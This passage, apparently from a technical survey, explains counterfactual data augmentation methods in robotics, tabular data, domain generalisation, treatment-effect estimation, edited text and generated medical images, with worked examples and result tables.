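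The main test was a simulated kitchen, where the demonstrations followed only a few fixed sequences of tasks. The light, for instance, was only ever on when the microwave was open. In the test, each object other than the target had a 50% chance of starting in a random state. The success rates were:

| Task | CAIAC | CoDA with learned mask | No augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 81% | 18% | 7% |
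| Microwave | 75% | 7% | 1% |
| Sliding cabinet | 14% | 10% | 7% |
| Burner | 13% | 1% | 1% |
| Light switch | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Hinged cabinet | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No demonstration began with either cabinet or the light switch, so the data contained no movements from the arm's starting position to any of them. Swapping objects cannot create these movements.

In a two-cube pushing task, CoDA with a learned mask did worse than no augmentation. The cause was probably the mask more than the swapping, since the hand-written 10 cm rule had worked well in similar tasks in 2020. CAIAC helped in the two-cube task when only a fifth of the data was available, but made little difference with the full dataset. With the smaller dataset, generating extra data from an ordinary learned model worked even better than CAIAC. But that model did badly in a task where the cubes were scattered in the test after always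 being lined up in training, which is the kind of misleading pattern that swapping removes.

### Variations since CAIAC

In *RoCoDA*, Ameperosa, Collins and colleagues (2024) used swapping to train robots that imitate demonstrations. They started a new phase of each demonstration whenever the gripper opened or closed, and used one graph per phase. They could then swap independent objects with their counterparts from the same phase of another demonstration.

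*Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) swaps variables that have no estimated effect on the reward. This rule is riskier because, if the reward depends only on where the mug is, the arm can be swapped even while it is pushing the mug. The result is again a mug that moves by itself. The augmentation did no visible harm in eight simulated movement tasks, but most of the gains were small. On one task, the average score was 6,418 with it and 6,231 without.

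*Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Chuck, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents a better test for interaction. The test uses a model trained on scenes with various objects missing to predict whether an object would have moved differently if the other object had not been there. Selecting useful training episodes with this test made learning up to four times as efficient, and the test could also serve as a mask for swapping.

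Two papers use more than a causal graph. *Static In, Dynamic Out* (2026) moves the object in recorded grasping demonstrations and adjusts the robot's action to keep the hand in the same position relative to it. This requires knowing how the correct action changes when the object moves. *WhatIf* (2026) uses a simulator to produce pairs of runs that differ by a controlled intervention, so a model can learn from true counterfactuals of simulated scenes.

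### Shuffling residuals between rows

A causal graph can also help augment tabular data. In *Data Augmentation via Causal-Residual Bootstrapping*, Gajewski, Xiao and Mazaheri (2026) present CRB, a two-stage method that takes a graph as given and estimates the missing equations from the data, assuming additive noise.

1. Fit a model that predicts each variable from its direct causes, and save the residuals.
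2. Build new rows one variable at a time, with causes before effects. If a variable has no causes in the graph, draw one of its recorded values. Otherwise, predict it from the new row's values and add a residual drawn at random from the whole dataset.

The regression method of Mohebbi and colleagues keeps each residual with its own row, so the effect of a bidding war on a house's price stays with that house. CRB assigns that residual to another house. Its rows are therefore new members of the population implied by the graph and the fitted models, rather than counterfactual versions of recorded units.

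The benefit comes from the missing arrows, because each one fixes a coefficient at zero and leaves fewer numbers to estimate from the same data. Gajewski and colleagues prove that, in a linear model with normally distributed noise and a correct graph, using the graph reduces the expected prediction error by about C/N, where N is the number of real rows and C depends on the graph and the distribution. Doubling the dataset therefore halves the gain. In the linear case, there is no gain if every input directly affects the outcome and the outcome affects none of them, because CRB's model of the outcome is then ordinary regression.

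One test of CRB used the Causal Chamber, a laboratory device with lights, sensors and polarisers whose causal graph follows from its physical construction. Models learned to predict each variable from the others, using 100 real rows. CRB had the lowest average error of all the methods, and on its worst variable it increased the error by only 0.006. An older graph-based method did worse than no augmentation. CRB's advantage shrank with larger samples, as expected from the theory.

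The results were mixed when an algorithm had to learn the graph from 100 rows. Compared with training on the real rows, training on the generated rows alone lowered error from 0.422 to 0.383 on the Causal Chamber, but raised it from 0.364 to 0.457 on Boston house prices and slightly on two wine datasets. On a protein dataset, the average error fell from 0.998 to 0.766, but with wide uncertainty. A diffusion model that used no graph beat CRB on three of the five datasets. Like the tests of CRDA, these comparisons did not measure what happens when someone sets a variable.

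### Wrong arrows and hidden confounders

An unnecessary arrow usually does less damage than a missing one, because it mainly rules out some valid swaps, while a missing arrow allows false examples such as the sliding mug. In the hook experiment, the graph wrongly showed the hook affecting both boxes at all times, but MoCoDA still worked well because a model can learn that an effect is zero. Gajewski and colleagues warn that missing or reversed arrows in a learned graph can also undermine CRB.

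A hidden confounder can connect parts that never touch. Suppose two mugs stand far apart on a ship's table, and both slide when the ship rolls. A distance rule would treat them as separate, so swapping could produce an example in which one slides left while the other slides right. CoDA's assumption of independent noise excludes this case, but the mask cannot detect it if the recordings leave out the ship's motion.

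Even a correct graph and correct swaps may not remove confounding. In the runners example, where keenness is the hidden confounder, gear has no effect on performance, so we can swap gear between runners while keeping their training and performance the same. Every new example is a true counterfactual, because a runner would have performed just as well with someone else's gear.

Regression on the swapped examples correctly gives gear a coefficient of 0. But the coefficient for training rises from 4/3 to 3/2, further from its true value of 1, because training is now the only clue to keenness. The causal excess risk still falls, from 2/3 to 1/2. CRB gives the same coefficients if its graph has an arrow from training to performance and none from gear.

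This improvement would fail an ordinary validation test, because it raises the average squared error on recorded runners from 4/3 to 3/2. No amount of gear swapping will bring the training coefficient down to 1. That requires examples in which a runner's training changes, and we can't label those without knowing how much training affects the outcome.

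## What can domain labels, matched examples or measured covariates supply?

Researchers often have extra data about what links treatment and outcome. A photo archive may list the country each picture comes from, a hospital may have scanned the same patients on two machines, and a medical study may record each patient's age and blood pressure. Akbar and colleagues classify methods that use such data under counterfactual augmentation with auxiliary variables. These methods don't need a complete set of structural equations, but each assumes a particular causal graph.

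### Changing the landscape after taking the photo

*Domain generalisation* means training a model on data from several sources, known as domains, so that it also works on data from a new source. Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2021), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, use the example of cows and camels. A photo from Switzerland is more likely to show a cow on green pasture than a camel in a desert. The country influences both the animal and the landscape, so a model can learn to identify camels by the sand, and then fail on a camel in a field. Their graph has these arrows:

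- from a hidden confounder to the domain and to the label
- from the domain to some features of the image, such as the colours of the landscape
- from the label to other features, such as the shape of the animal
- from both sets of features to the image

The problem is anticausal, so even a good predictor does not estimate a treatment effect.

A photographer could break the link between animal and landscape by taking cows to the desert. Ilse and colleagues ask when editing existing photos would have the same result. Let h_d stand for the features that the domain causes, h_y for the features that the label causes, and f_X for the process that turns them into an image. Their condition, *intervention-augmentation equivariance*, is

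aug(f_X(h_d, h_y)) = f_X(do(h_d), h_y)

The condition holds if taking the photo and then altering it (the left side) produces the same image as randomly changing the landscape and then taking the photo (the right side).

Suppose an image has two pixels. The background contributes brightness a to the first and b to the second, and the animal adds s to both, so the image is (a + s, b + s). Swapping the pixels gives (b + s, a + s), which is the photo that would have resulted from swapping the two parts of the background in the actual scene, so the condition holds. If the animal covers only the first pixel, the image is (a + s, b), and swapping the pixels gives (b, a + s). This swap moves the animal as well as the background, so the condition fails.

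An augmentation that meets the condition produces a counterfactual image each time it is applied, and a large set of these images approximates data from a real intervention. This doesn't require measuring h_d, because a random change works whatever the original value was. Setting h_d to a standard value would be harder because it requires estimating h_d first. Ilse and colleagues use this difference to explain an earlier finding on tissue slides from nine laboratories, where randomly changing the colours worked better than normalising them.

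### Picking augmentations with a domain classifier

In practice, someone has to work out which augmentations affect the right features. Ilse and colleagues use the domain labels for this, in an algorithm called SDA:

1. Divide the images from the training domains into a training set and a validation set.
2. For each of ten candidate augmentations, such as rotations, flips and changes of hue, train a classifier to guess the domain from the augmented training images. Record its accuracy on the validation set.
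3. Choose the augmentation with the lowest accuracy, averaged over five runs, together with any others within its standard error.
4. Train the label predictor on images altered in the chosen ways.

If random rotation makes the domain hard to guess, it probably disrupts domain-caused features, but this doesn't show that the label-caused features survived. Turning every image black would also make the domain impossible to guess, and Ilse and colleagues chose the strength of each augmentation to avoid such extremes. But because domain and label are correlated, the animal is a clue to the landscape, so an augmentation that obscures the animal can also make the domain harder to guess.

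The first experiment used simulated data with five domain-caused and five label-caused features. A hidden confounder linked domain and label in the training data, but the domain varied independently in the test data. The augmentation added random noise between −10 and 10 to some features. When noise was added to all five domain-caused features, linear regression matched the best result, which came from a regression that used only the label-caused features. Such large noise makes the domain-caused features poor predictors, so regression gives them little weight. Adding noise to label-caused features alone increased the error.

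The augmentation could be quite inaccurate and still help. Its error was lower than that of ordinary regression as long as it added noise to at least three domain-caused features, even if it also added noise to some label-caused ones.

The next test used handwritten digits rotated by 0°, 30°, 60° or 90°, with each angle as a domain and a different mix of digits at each angle. SDA always chose rotation, which cut the domain classifier's average accuracy to 65%, compared with 89–99% for the other candidates. The accuracy of the digit predictor at an angle left out of training was:

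| Angle left out | Ordinary training | With random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 75.4% | 96.1% |
| 30° | 93.4% | 95.9% |
| 60° | 94.5% | 95.7% |
| 90° | 79.6% | 95.9% |

Most of the gain came at 0° and 90°, where the test angle lay outside the range of the training angles. At 30° and 60° the correlation between angle and digit was also present, but the gain was at most 2.5 percentage points. Random rotation therefore probably helped more by supplying examples at the missing angle than by breaking the correlation.

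PACS is a harder benchmark, with photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. SDA selected changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Average accuracy on the style left out of training rose from 67.1% to 74.9%, compared with 73.4% for the best of eight other methods. The largest gain was on sketches, from 54% to 72%. These figures are dated because they come from AlexNet, an image model from 2012.

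The selection was close. The domain classifier's accuracy on PACS was between 96.0% and 97.0% with every candidate, and brightness qualified at 96.46% while horizontal flips did not at 96.54%. The colour changes also left many other clues to an image's style, so they were far from a complete intervention on the domain-caused features. They still helped, which is consistent with the simulation, where partial coverage was often enough.

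Using all ten augmentations at once was much worse than using the chosen ones. Accuracy was 70.5% on the rotated digits and 58.8% on PACS, both lower than with ordinary training. Random rotation was one of the harmful augmentations on PACS. A rotated elephant is still an elephant, but animals usually stand upright, and a model can use this to recognise them. Ilse and colleagues conclude that describing augmentations as label-preserving is not enough.

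The assumption most likely to fail first is that the augmentation changes everything the domain causes and nothing the label causes. Ilse and colleagues acknowledge that one usually can't check this in a real application.

### Why the domain labels alone are not enough

Another way to use domain labels is to train a model whose internal representation of the images has the same distribution in every domain. Ilse and colleagues extend an earlier proof that this can fail when domain and label are correlated. Suppose camels make up 90% of the pictures in one domain and 10% in another. If the representation has the same distribution in both, the model must predict "camel" for the same fraction q of images in both. Its error rates in the two domains are then at least |0.9 − q| and |0.1 − q|, which add up to at least 0.8.

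A natural fix is to require the same distribution only among images with the same label. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2020) shows that this can fail too. In a medical version of its example, a patient is ill if a quantity in the body is above zero. Each scanner adds its own offset to its reading of that quantity and also reports the offset. Within each range below, all values are equally likely.

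| Scanner | Offset | True value, ill | True value, healthy | Reading, ill | Reading, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 to 3 | −2 to 0 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Second | 2 | 0 to 2 | −3 to −1 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| New | 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 |

The first two scanners supply the training data. Their readings have the same distribution as each other among ill patients, and also among healthy patients, so the raw reading meets the requirement. A cut-off of 1.5 classifies every training patient correctly. On the new scanner, the same cut-off detects only a quarter of ill patients, and overall accuracy falls to 62.5%. Classifying by the reading minus the offset would be correct for every patient, but that quantity does not meet the requirement, because the first scanner's patients have higher true values than the second's.

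Scanning one patient on both machines reveals the problem. If the patient's true value is 1, the first scanner gives a reading of 2 and the second gives 3, but subtracting each scanner's offset gives 1 both times.

### Training on matched pairs

Mahajan and colleagues generalise this idea. In their graph, an *object*, such as a patient, has causal features that determine the label. The domain and the object together produce other features, and the image contains both kinds. Objects may be unevenly spread across domains, as in the scanner example. Two images of the same object in different domains are counterfactual versions of each other, and recording them requires no structural equation. The training objective is

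classification error + λ · (total distance between the representations of matched images)

The second term penalises any representation that changes with the domain. On its own it would favour giving every image the same representation, which the first term prevents. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Mahajan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data from each training domain, some value of λ gives the best possible classifier. The proof requires the domain's effect on an object to be partly random. If every image in one domain were rotated by exactly 30°, a model could learn to undo that rotation and still fail on images rotated by 50°. In a simulation where an easily learned feature no longer predicted the label at test time, matched pairs raised accuracy from 58% to 78%, while seven other methods reached at most 65%.

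When nobody knows which images show the same object, Mahajan and colleagues estimate the pairs with an algorithm called MatchDG:

1. Pair each image with a random image that has the same label but comes from another domain.
2. Train a representation that brings paired images closer together and pushes images with different labels apart.
3. Every few rounds, pair each image again with its nearest same-label image from another domain.
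4. When the representation settles, compute the final pairs and train a classifier with the objective above.

The method was trained on digits rotated by angles between 0° and 90°, then tested on digits at 0° and 90°. The benchmark creates its domains by rotating the same images, so the true pairs are available for comparison.

| Training angles | Ordinary training | Random same-label pairs | MatchDG pairs | True pairs |
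|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15°, 30°, 45°, 60°, 75° | 93.0% | 93.4% | 95.1% | 96.0% |
| 30°, 45°, 60° | 76.2% | 78.3% | 83.6% | 89.7% |
| 30°, 45° | 59.7% | 63.8% | 69.7% | 80.4% |

MatchDG closed about half of the gap between ordinary training and training with true pairs, although only 29% of its pairs were correct. The guarantee does not cover this benchmark even with the true pairs, because every image in a domain has the same rotation.

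MatchDG depends on the assumption that images with the same label have more similar causal features than images with different labels. This is probably the first assumption to fail, and it is false in the scanner example. A patient with a true value of 0.1 is ill but is much closer to a healthy patient at −0.1 than to an ill one at 3. The assumption could fail in the same way for any disease that ranges from mild to severe.

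Known pairs avoid this assumption, but they help only if the two images differ in the misleading feature. In an experiment on chest X-rays from three sources, Mahajan and colleagues shifted all the healthy training images downwards, so that position predicted pneumonia in the training data. They did not shift the test images. Their hybrid version of MatchDG adds known pairs, each made of an original image and an altered copy.

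| Source left out | Ordinary training | MatchDG | Hybrid | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSNA | 55.1% | 58.2% | 64.3% | 58.6% |
| CheXpert | 60.9% | 59.0% | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| NIH | 53.4% | 53.2% | 57.6% | 54.7% |

MatchDG's results are weak because it pairs healthy images with other healthy images that all have the same shift, so a model can rely on the shift without penalty. SDA's domain classifier also misses the shift, because a shift that is equally common in every training domain doesn't help distinguish the domains. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that the mixed results come instead from the variety of images within each source.

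### Borrowing outcomes from similar units

Measured covariates can help with a different problem, where the treatment does cause the outcome and we want to know how its effect varies between units. Aloui, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *CATE Estimation With Potential Outcome Imputation From Local Regression*, consider a treatment with two options, 0 and 1. Let Y(0) and Y(1) be a unit's outcomes under each option, only one of which anyone can observe, and let W be its covariates. The target is the *conditional average treatment effect*:

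τ(w) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | W = w]

Treated and untreated units often have different covariates, so an estimator may have to guess how treated units of some kind would have done untreated. Aloui and colleagues reduce the imbalance by filling in missing outcomes where similar units make this fairly safe. Their method, COCOA, has four steps:

1. Train a neural network to judge from the covariates whether two units with the same treatment had similar outcomes.
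2. For each unit, use this network to find its neighbours among units that received the other treatment.
3. If there are enough neighbours, fit a simple regression to their outcomes, and use it to predict what the unit's outcome would have been under their treatment.
4. Add a copy of the unit with the other treatment and the predicted outcome. Then train any effect estimator on the enlarged dataset.

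Suppose an unfertilised tomato plant in a half-shaded spot yielded 5 kilos, and three fertilised plants in similar spots yielded 7, 8 and 9. Averaging those three predicts that the first plant would have yielded 8 kilos with fertiliser. If unfertilised plants in such spots average 4 kilos, this one did a kilo better than expected, so the additive rule described earlier would predict 9. COCOA does not use the plant's observed yield to predict its unobserved one. *Retrospective Counterfactual Prediction by Conditioning on the Factual Outcome* (2026) criticises matching methods for this, because it amounts to assuming that a unit's two outcomes are independent given its covariates. That is a poor assumption for predicting an individual counterfactual, but it does no harm when estimating τ(w), which is an average over similar units.

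Like ADIGen, the method needs overlap, so units with any given covariates must have some chance of receiving either treatment. It also needs *unconfoundedness*, which means that, among units with the same covariates, treatment is unrelated to the two potential outcomes. Aloui and colleagues then give this bound:

average squared error in τ ≤ 4 · (L + 2·V + s·B)

L is the estimator's average squared error on the enlarged dataset. V measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the mix of covariates and treatments in that dataset is from the mix in a randomised trial. The last term multiplies s, the share of filled-in rows, by B, the average squared error of their outcomes. Filling in more rows makes the data more like a trial's but gives errors in those rows more weight. If every unit gets a second row, V falls to zero, but the result is useless if the new outcomes are random guesses.

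The bound is more useful for describing this trade-off than for calculation. Measuring yields in grams instead of kilograms multiplies every squared error by a million but leaves V unchanged, so the inequality cannot hold in general unless the errors are bounded.

Aloui and colleagues tested seven effect estimators on three benchmarks. The error in τ fell in 20 of the 21 combinations and stayed the same in the other, although many of the differences were small. Four of the estimators had these errors before and after augmentation, measured as the square root of the average squared error:

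| Effect estimator | Twins | News | Infant health (IHDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network for both treatments (S-learner) | 0.90 → 0.81 | 3.83 → 3.80 | 1.85 → 0.86 |
| One network per treatment (T-learner) | 0.11 → 0.10 | 4.79 → 4.73 | 2.03 → 1.69 |
| Network that balances the groups (CFR-Wass) | 0.50 → 0.14 | 3.51 → 3.47 | 0.85 → 0.83 |
| Decision trees (causal forest) | 0.57 → 0.51 | 3.58 → 3.56 | 0.72 → 0.63 |

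Results for the average effect over all units were less consistent. Adding two simulated datasets reduced the error in 27 of 35 combinations but increased it in five, including the T-learner on the news data, where it rose from 0.49 to 0.76.

The choice of neighbours mattered. For CFR-Wass on the infant health data, selecting neighbours by ordinary distance between covariates gave an error of 3.32, about four times the error without augmentation. Selecting them by propensity, the estimated chance of treatment, gave an error of 3.94.

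Unconfoundedness is likely to fail before overlap does, and its failure is harder to detect. Poor overlap shows up as a lack of neighbours in the other treatment group, while a hidden confounder leaves no such sign. COCOA does not impute outcomes for units without close neighbours, which keeps bad guesses out of the data but also means that the method adds nothing where the two groups differ most.

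Suppose a drug has no effect, and the records include patients' age but not the severity of their illness. Half of the 60-year-olds are severely ill. The recovery rate is 40% for severe cases and 80% for mild ones. Doctors give the drug to three-quarters of the severe cases and a quarter of the mild ones, so 50% of the treated 60-year-olds recover, compared with 70% of the untreated. Matching by age therefore assigns untreated patients a 50% recovery rate if they had taken the drug, and treated patients a 70% rate if they had not, which makes the drug appear to reduce recovery by 20 percentage points.

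The enlarged dataset would still look like a trial, with the same ages in both groups. The infant health and twins benchmarks could not reveal this problem, because their simulated outcomes depend only on recorded covariates and random noise.

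## How well do edited texts and generated images serve as counterfactuals?

In the robot examples, every object had its own recorded position, so a program could replace one position without changing the others. A film review has no separate entry for its genre, and a photograph has none for its background. Somebody has to rewrite the review or redraw the photograph, which may also change parts that were meant to stay the same.

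Such edits either change the label or keep it. Suppose 50 reviews are of horror films, 40 of them negative, and 50 are of romances, 40 of them positive. An editor can change the labels by reversing each verdict and keeping the film, which adds 40 positive and 10 negative horror reviews. Or the editor can keep the verdicts and swap the genres, which adds the same number of each. Either way, each genre ends up with 50 positive and 50 negative reviews, so genre no longer predicts the verdict.

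Like the earlier test with coloured digits, most of the studies below are only weak evidence about treatment effects.

### Reversing the verdict

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to revise about 2,500 IMDb film reviews. They asked the workers to reverse each review's verdict, keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One edit changed a rating of 3 out of 10 to 8 out of 10. Another put sceptical quotation marks around "thriller-drama". Each revision took about five minutes and cost 65 cents.

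The method needs no structural equations because it relies on the editors' understanding of language. It assumes that they change everything that bears on the verdict and nothing else. Even if they do, the result is only one of many possible reversed reviews, and it may not be what the original writer would have written about a better film. Two workers edited each review, and both changed only about a quarter of the word positions that either of them changed.

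The table gives accuracy for BERT and for a simple linear classifier based on word frequencies.

| Training reviews | Linear, original test | Linear, revised test | BERT, original test | BERT, revised test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

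The linear classifier trained on original reviews did no better than chance on revised ones. It had learned to associate "romantic" with positive reviews and "horror" with negative ones, and editors had left those words in place. Training on both versions removed these associations but lowered accuracy on original reviews by one or two percentage points, compared with training on the same number of reviews, all of them originals.

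The high scores on revised reviews are partly due to the models learning how the workers edit. BERT could tell a revised review from an original 77% of the time. Text from other sources is therefore a better test, and the edits still helped there. Across five models and three sources (Amazon, Twitter and Yelp), training on both original and revised reviews beat training on the same number of reviews, all original, in 14 of 15 comparisons. BERT's accuracy on Amazon reviews rose from 80.0% to 85.1%.

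Results were less encouraging for *natural language inference*, where a model judges whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that adding edited pairs helped on text from new sources, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary pairs. The edited pairs sometimes made models less robust on deliberately difficult tests. If editing a pair takes as long as writing a new one, there is no obvious reason to collect edits as training data, although they remain useful for testing models.

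### When editors change only some of what matters

Joshi and He (2021) offer an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. In one example, a picture caption that mentions a lady's two children eating pizza is paired with the sentence "The two children near the lady are eating something". An editor can create a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". Changing "two" to "three" would also create one, but if editors always change the verb, the number stays the same while the label flips. In the training data, the number then appears irrelevant to the label, as the word "horror" did in the film reviews.

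A small calculation, based on the linear model that Joshi and He use, shows the cost. Let the label be +1 or −1, and suppose there are three clues, each equal to the label plus independent noise of variance 1. The verb and the number really matter, while sentence length is spurious. An edit moves a clue by 2 towards the opposite label. Least squares then gives these weights, and these accuracies when the link between length and label changes:

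| Training data | Weights on verb, number, length | Accuracy if length becomes pure noise | Accuracy if its link reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 88% | 72% |
| With edits to the verb | 1/2, 0, 0 | 84% | 84% |
| With edits to verb and number | 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 92% | 92% |

Incomplete edits remove both the spurious clue and a good one. Whether this helps overall depends on how misleading the spurious clue becomes. Joshi and He prove that editing too small a share of the features that matter can leave a model further from the ideal than not editing at all.

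They then sorted real edits by type and trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on 1,400 sentence pairs at a time. Accuracy on three types of edited test pair was:

| Training pairs | Words inserted | Words replaced | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Words inserted | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |
| Words replaced | 68.6% | 79.7% | 66.0% |
| Phrases replaced | 76.4% | 77.1% | 66.8% |

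Training on inserted words made the model better at handling inserted words but much worse at handling negation. Training on replaced phrases, the broadest type of edit, reduced accuracy on other types the least. Narrow edits don't always reduce accuracy on other types, though. In a second task, with yes-or-no questions about a passage, training on replaced words improved accuracy on all five types tested. Joshi and He also found that including more types of edit in a training set of fixed size raised accuracy on text from other sources.

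Crowd workers also habitually make certain edits, such as inserting "not" to create a contradiction. Joshi and He found that the edited inference data strengthened the association between negation and contradiction, which the edits were supposed to weaken.

*Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) keeps the edits as they are and changes the training. It adds two constraints, based on the structure of the edited pairs, to encourage a model to use more of the features that matter. The constraints improved results on text from other sources by 1.0% to 5.9%. More varied edits seem a more direct fix, because an unedited clue looks the same in the pairs whether or not it matters.

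### Changing the writer and keeping the diagnosis

Label-preserving edits avoid some of this trouble. If an edit changes only a doctor's writing style, it preserves everything that bears on the diagnosis, including details nobody has listed, so the original label still applies. The editor must instead know which nuisance to change and how.

*Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) considers hospitals that send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers. A model can then use the caregiver's writing style as a shortcut, like the scanner in the earlier hospital example. The ideal dataset would contain the note each caregiver would have written about each patient.

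A language model that imitates a caregiver's notes may copy facts about her patients along with her style. Suppose one nurse mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records the reading. A model given only her notes may treat high readings as part of her style and invent them for other patients. Feder and colleagues therefore also use medications, laboratory results and vital signs. They mainly assume unconfoundedness, as in COCOA, but with the caregiver as the treatment and the note as the outcome.

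For hospital notes, their method CATO borrows *difference-in-differences*, a technique for estimating effects from changes over time. It works on the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent each note:

1. Take patient A, whose earlier progress note and discharge summary had the same author.
2. Find a patient B with similar medications, similar test results and the same first caregiver, but whose discharge summary had a different author.
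3. Subtract B's earlier note from B's discharge summary.
4. Add the difference to A's earlier note, and keep A's label.

If one of those numbers rose from 3 to 7 for B and was 2 in A's earlier note, it becomes 6 in the invented summary for A. This assumes that the new caregiver has the same effect on both patients. B's increase of 4 also includes any change in B's illness, so the patients have to be matched on their condition as well as their caregivers.

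Feder and colleagues trained models on records from one hospital database and tested them on notes from elsewhere. When the task was to identify medical conditions, CATO raised precision by more than 7 percentage points and recall by more than 8. It did better than reweighting the data and several methods that penalise unstable predictions. As expected, it did not help on notes from the original source.

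A second version asks a language model to rewrite each text in the style of matched examples. The researchers tried it on restaurant reviews that they had selected so that mentioning the food was correlated with the rating. Accuracy after that correlation changed was:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Asking a language model for more reviews | 62% |
| Original reviews only | 64% |
| Reweighting | 68% |
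| Rewriting in the style of a similar review | 70% |
| Rewriting with the food mention changed | 75% |

Unguided generation did worse than no augmentation, so the gain did not come simply from having more text. On the unmodified dataset, CATO scored 84%, compared with 85% for the original reviews alone.

Reweighting the data requires no invented notes, but it loses information when the spurious correlation is strong. Suppose half of all patients have a condition, and one of two doctors writes 95% of the notes for these patients while the other writes 95% of the notes for everyone else. To balance the data, each note that breaks the pattern needs a weight of 10, and each note that fits it needs about 0.53. The 1,000 notes in a dataset weighted this way carry about as much information as 190 equally weighted ones. Accurate counterfactuals avoid this loss, but the error bound that Feder and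 colleagues derive for CATO includes a term for inaccurate counterfactuals that does not shrink as the dataset grows. In their simulations, rewrites that moved the spurious features only about a fifth of the correct distance still beat the alternatives when the correlation was strong.

### When editors guess the context

Even a careful editor has to interpret the original text. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, imagine a model that should judge whether a product review is helpful, regardless of whether the reviewer liked the product. In their example, 90% of reviewers are straightforward and 10% are sarcastic, and half of each group like the product.

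| Reviewer | Likes the product | Dislikes the product |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | Positive tone | Negative tone |
| Sarcastic | Neutral tone | Positive tone |

An editor who sees a positive review will assume that a sincere reviewer liked the product. This is right 90% of the time, and reversing the sentiment then gives a review with a negative tone. In the other 10% of cases, a sarcastic reviewer disliked the product and would have written a neutral review if they had liked it. Pearl's first step, inferring the noise, would keep both possibilities. An editor who always picks the likelier one never writes the neutral version, so the model may still treat neutral reviews differently.

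Mouli and colleagues prove that guessing in this way never enforces more invariance than proper counterfactuals do, and in general enforces less. In their example, however, if neutral reviews with the same content also appear in the training data, an editor will recognise them as sarcastic and rewrite them with a positive tone, which supplies the missing counterfactuals. The problem is therefore worst when the unusual context is missing from the original data. The proposed remedy is to give editors all the likely contexts, or to draw contexts at random according to their probability. Mouli and colleagues did not test it experimentally.

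Crome, a 2025 method for training *reward models*, which score a language model's answers, uses both label-changing and label-preserving edits. Edits that change an answer's quality teach the reward model which differences should alter the score, and edits that change only superficial features teach it which should not. The two kinds complement each other because a model could satisfy every label-preserving pair by giving all answers the same score, while training only on label-changing pairs can run into the problem that Joshi and He describe.

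### Asking for a sketch of an elephant

Researchers can use text prompts to request image changes that would be hard to program, such as turning a cartoon into a photograph. In *Not Just Pretty Pictures*, Yuan, Pinto and colleagues (2022) used Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. Their main editing method partly covers a training image with noise, then has the model restore it, guided by a prompt such as "a sketch of an elephant". The new image keeps the original label.

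As in the work of Ilse and colleagues, the edit must change only what the environment causes, such as lighting or drawing style. Using an image generator avoids writing a separate program for each change, but the generator must carry out the request faithfully.

On four benchmarks, Yuan and colleagues trained classifiers on images in one style or setting and tested them on others. With images generated from the simplest prompts, average accuracy was about 5% higher than with PixMix, the best of ten other augmentation methods. PixMix was only 1.1% better than ordinary training. How the generator was conditioned on the prompt and the original image mattered most, followed by the wording of the prompts. Filtering out poor images did not consistently help.

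Two details make it hard to credit the gains to counterfactual editing. First, the prompts named the styles in the test, so the classifiers trained on imitation sketches before being tested on real ones. Ilse and colleagues, by contrast, chose their augmentations without any information about the test domain. Second, Yuan and colleagues found that retrieving images from the generator's training data was competitive in several cases, even though a retrieved sketch of a different elephant is not a counterfactual version of any training photo. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training on any sketches, just as rotation helped on digits mainly by supplying the missing angle.

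### Giving a patient fluid on the lungs

A medical image raises a further question, because changing one attribute may require changing others. Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, compared three designs for a generator of chest X-rays. Their causal graph has arrows from age to pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and from both age and effusion to lung volume. The designs differ in what happens when someone switches effusion on:

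- The *deterministic* design changes effusion and keeps age and lung volume fixed.
- The *undirected* design adjusts both age and lung volume to values that are typical of patients with effusion.
- The *causal* design reduces lung volume and keeps age fixed, because effusion affects the lungs but does not make anyone older.

To test the designs, Ibrahim and colleagues created a false link between sex and disease. At a bias level of 0.9, for example, 90% of the men in the training data were healthy and 90% of the women had effusion. They added one synthetic image per real one, with the proportions reversed, and trained a classifier to detect effusion. They tried both counterfactual versions of real scans and entirely new images as the synthetic images.

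The table gives the classifier's AUC on unbiased test data, averaged over bias levels and amounts of labelled data. AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a random patient with effusion a higher score than a random patient without it. The last column measures leakage as the average error in the patient's apparent age after an edit that was meant to change only effusion.

| Design | AUC, new images | AUC, counterfactuals | Age error |
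|---|---|---|---|
| No synthetic images | 78.9% | 78.9% | – |
| Deterministic | 80.7% | 79.8% | 3.5 years |
| Undirected | 82.2% | 81.5% | 9.7 years |
| Causal | 82.3% | 81.7% | 3.8 years |

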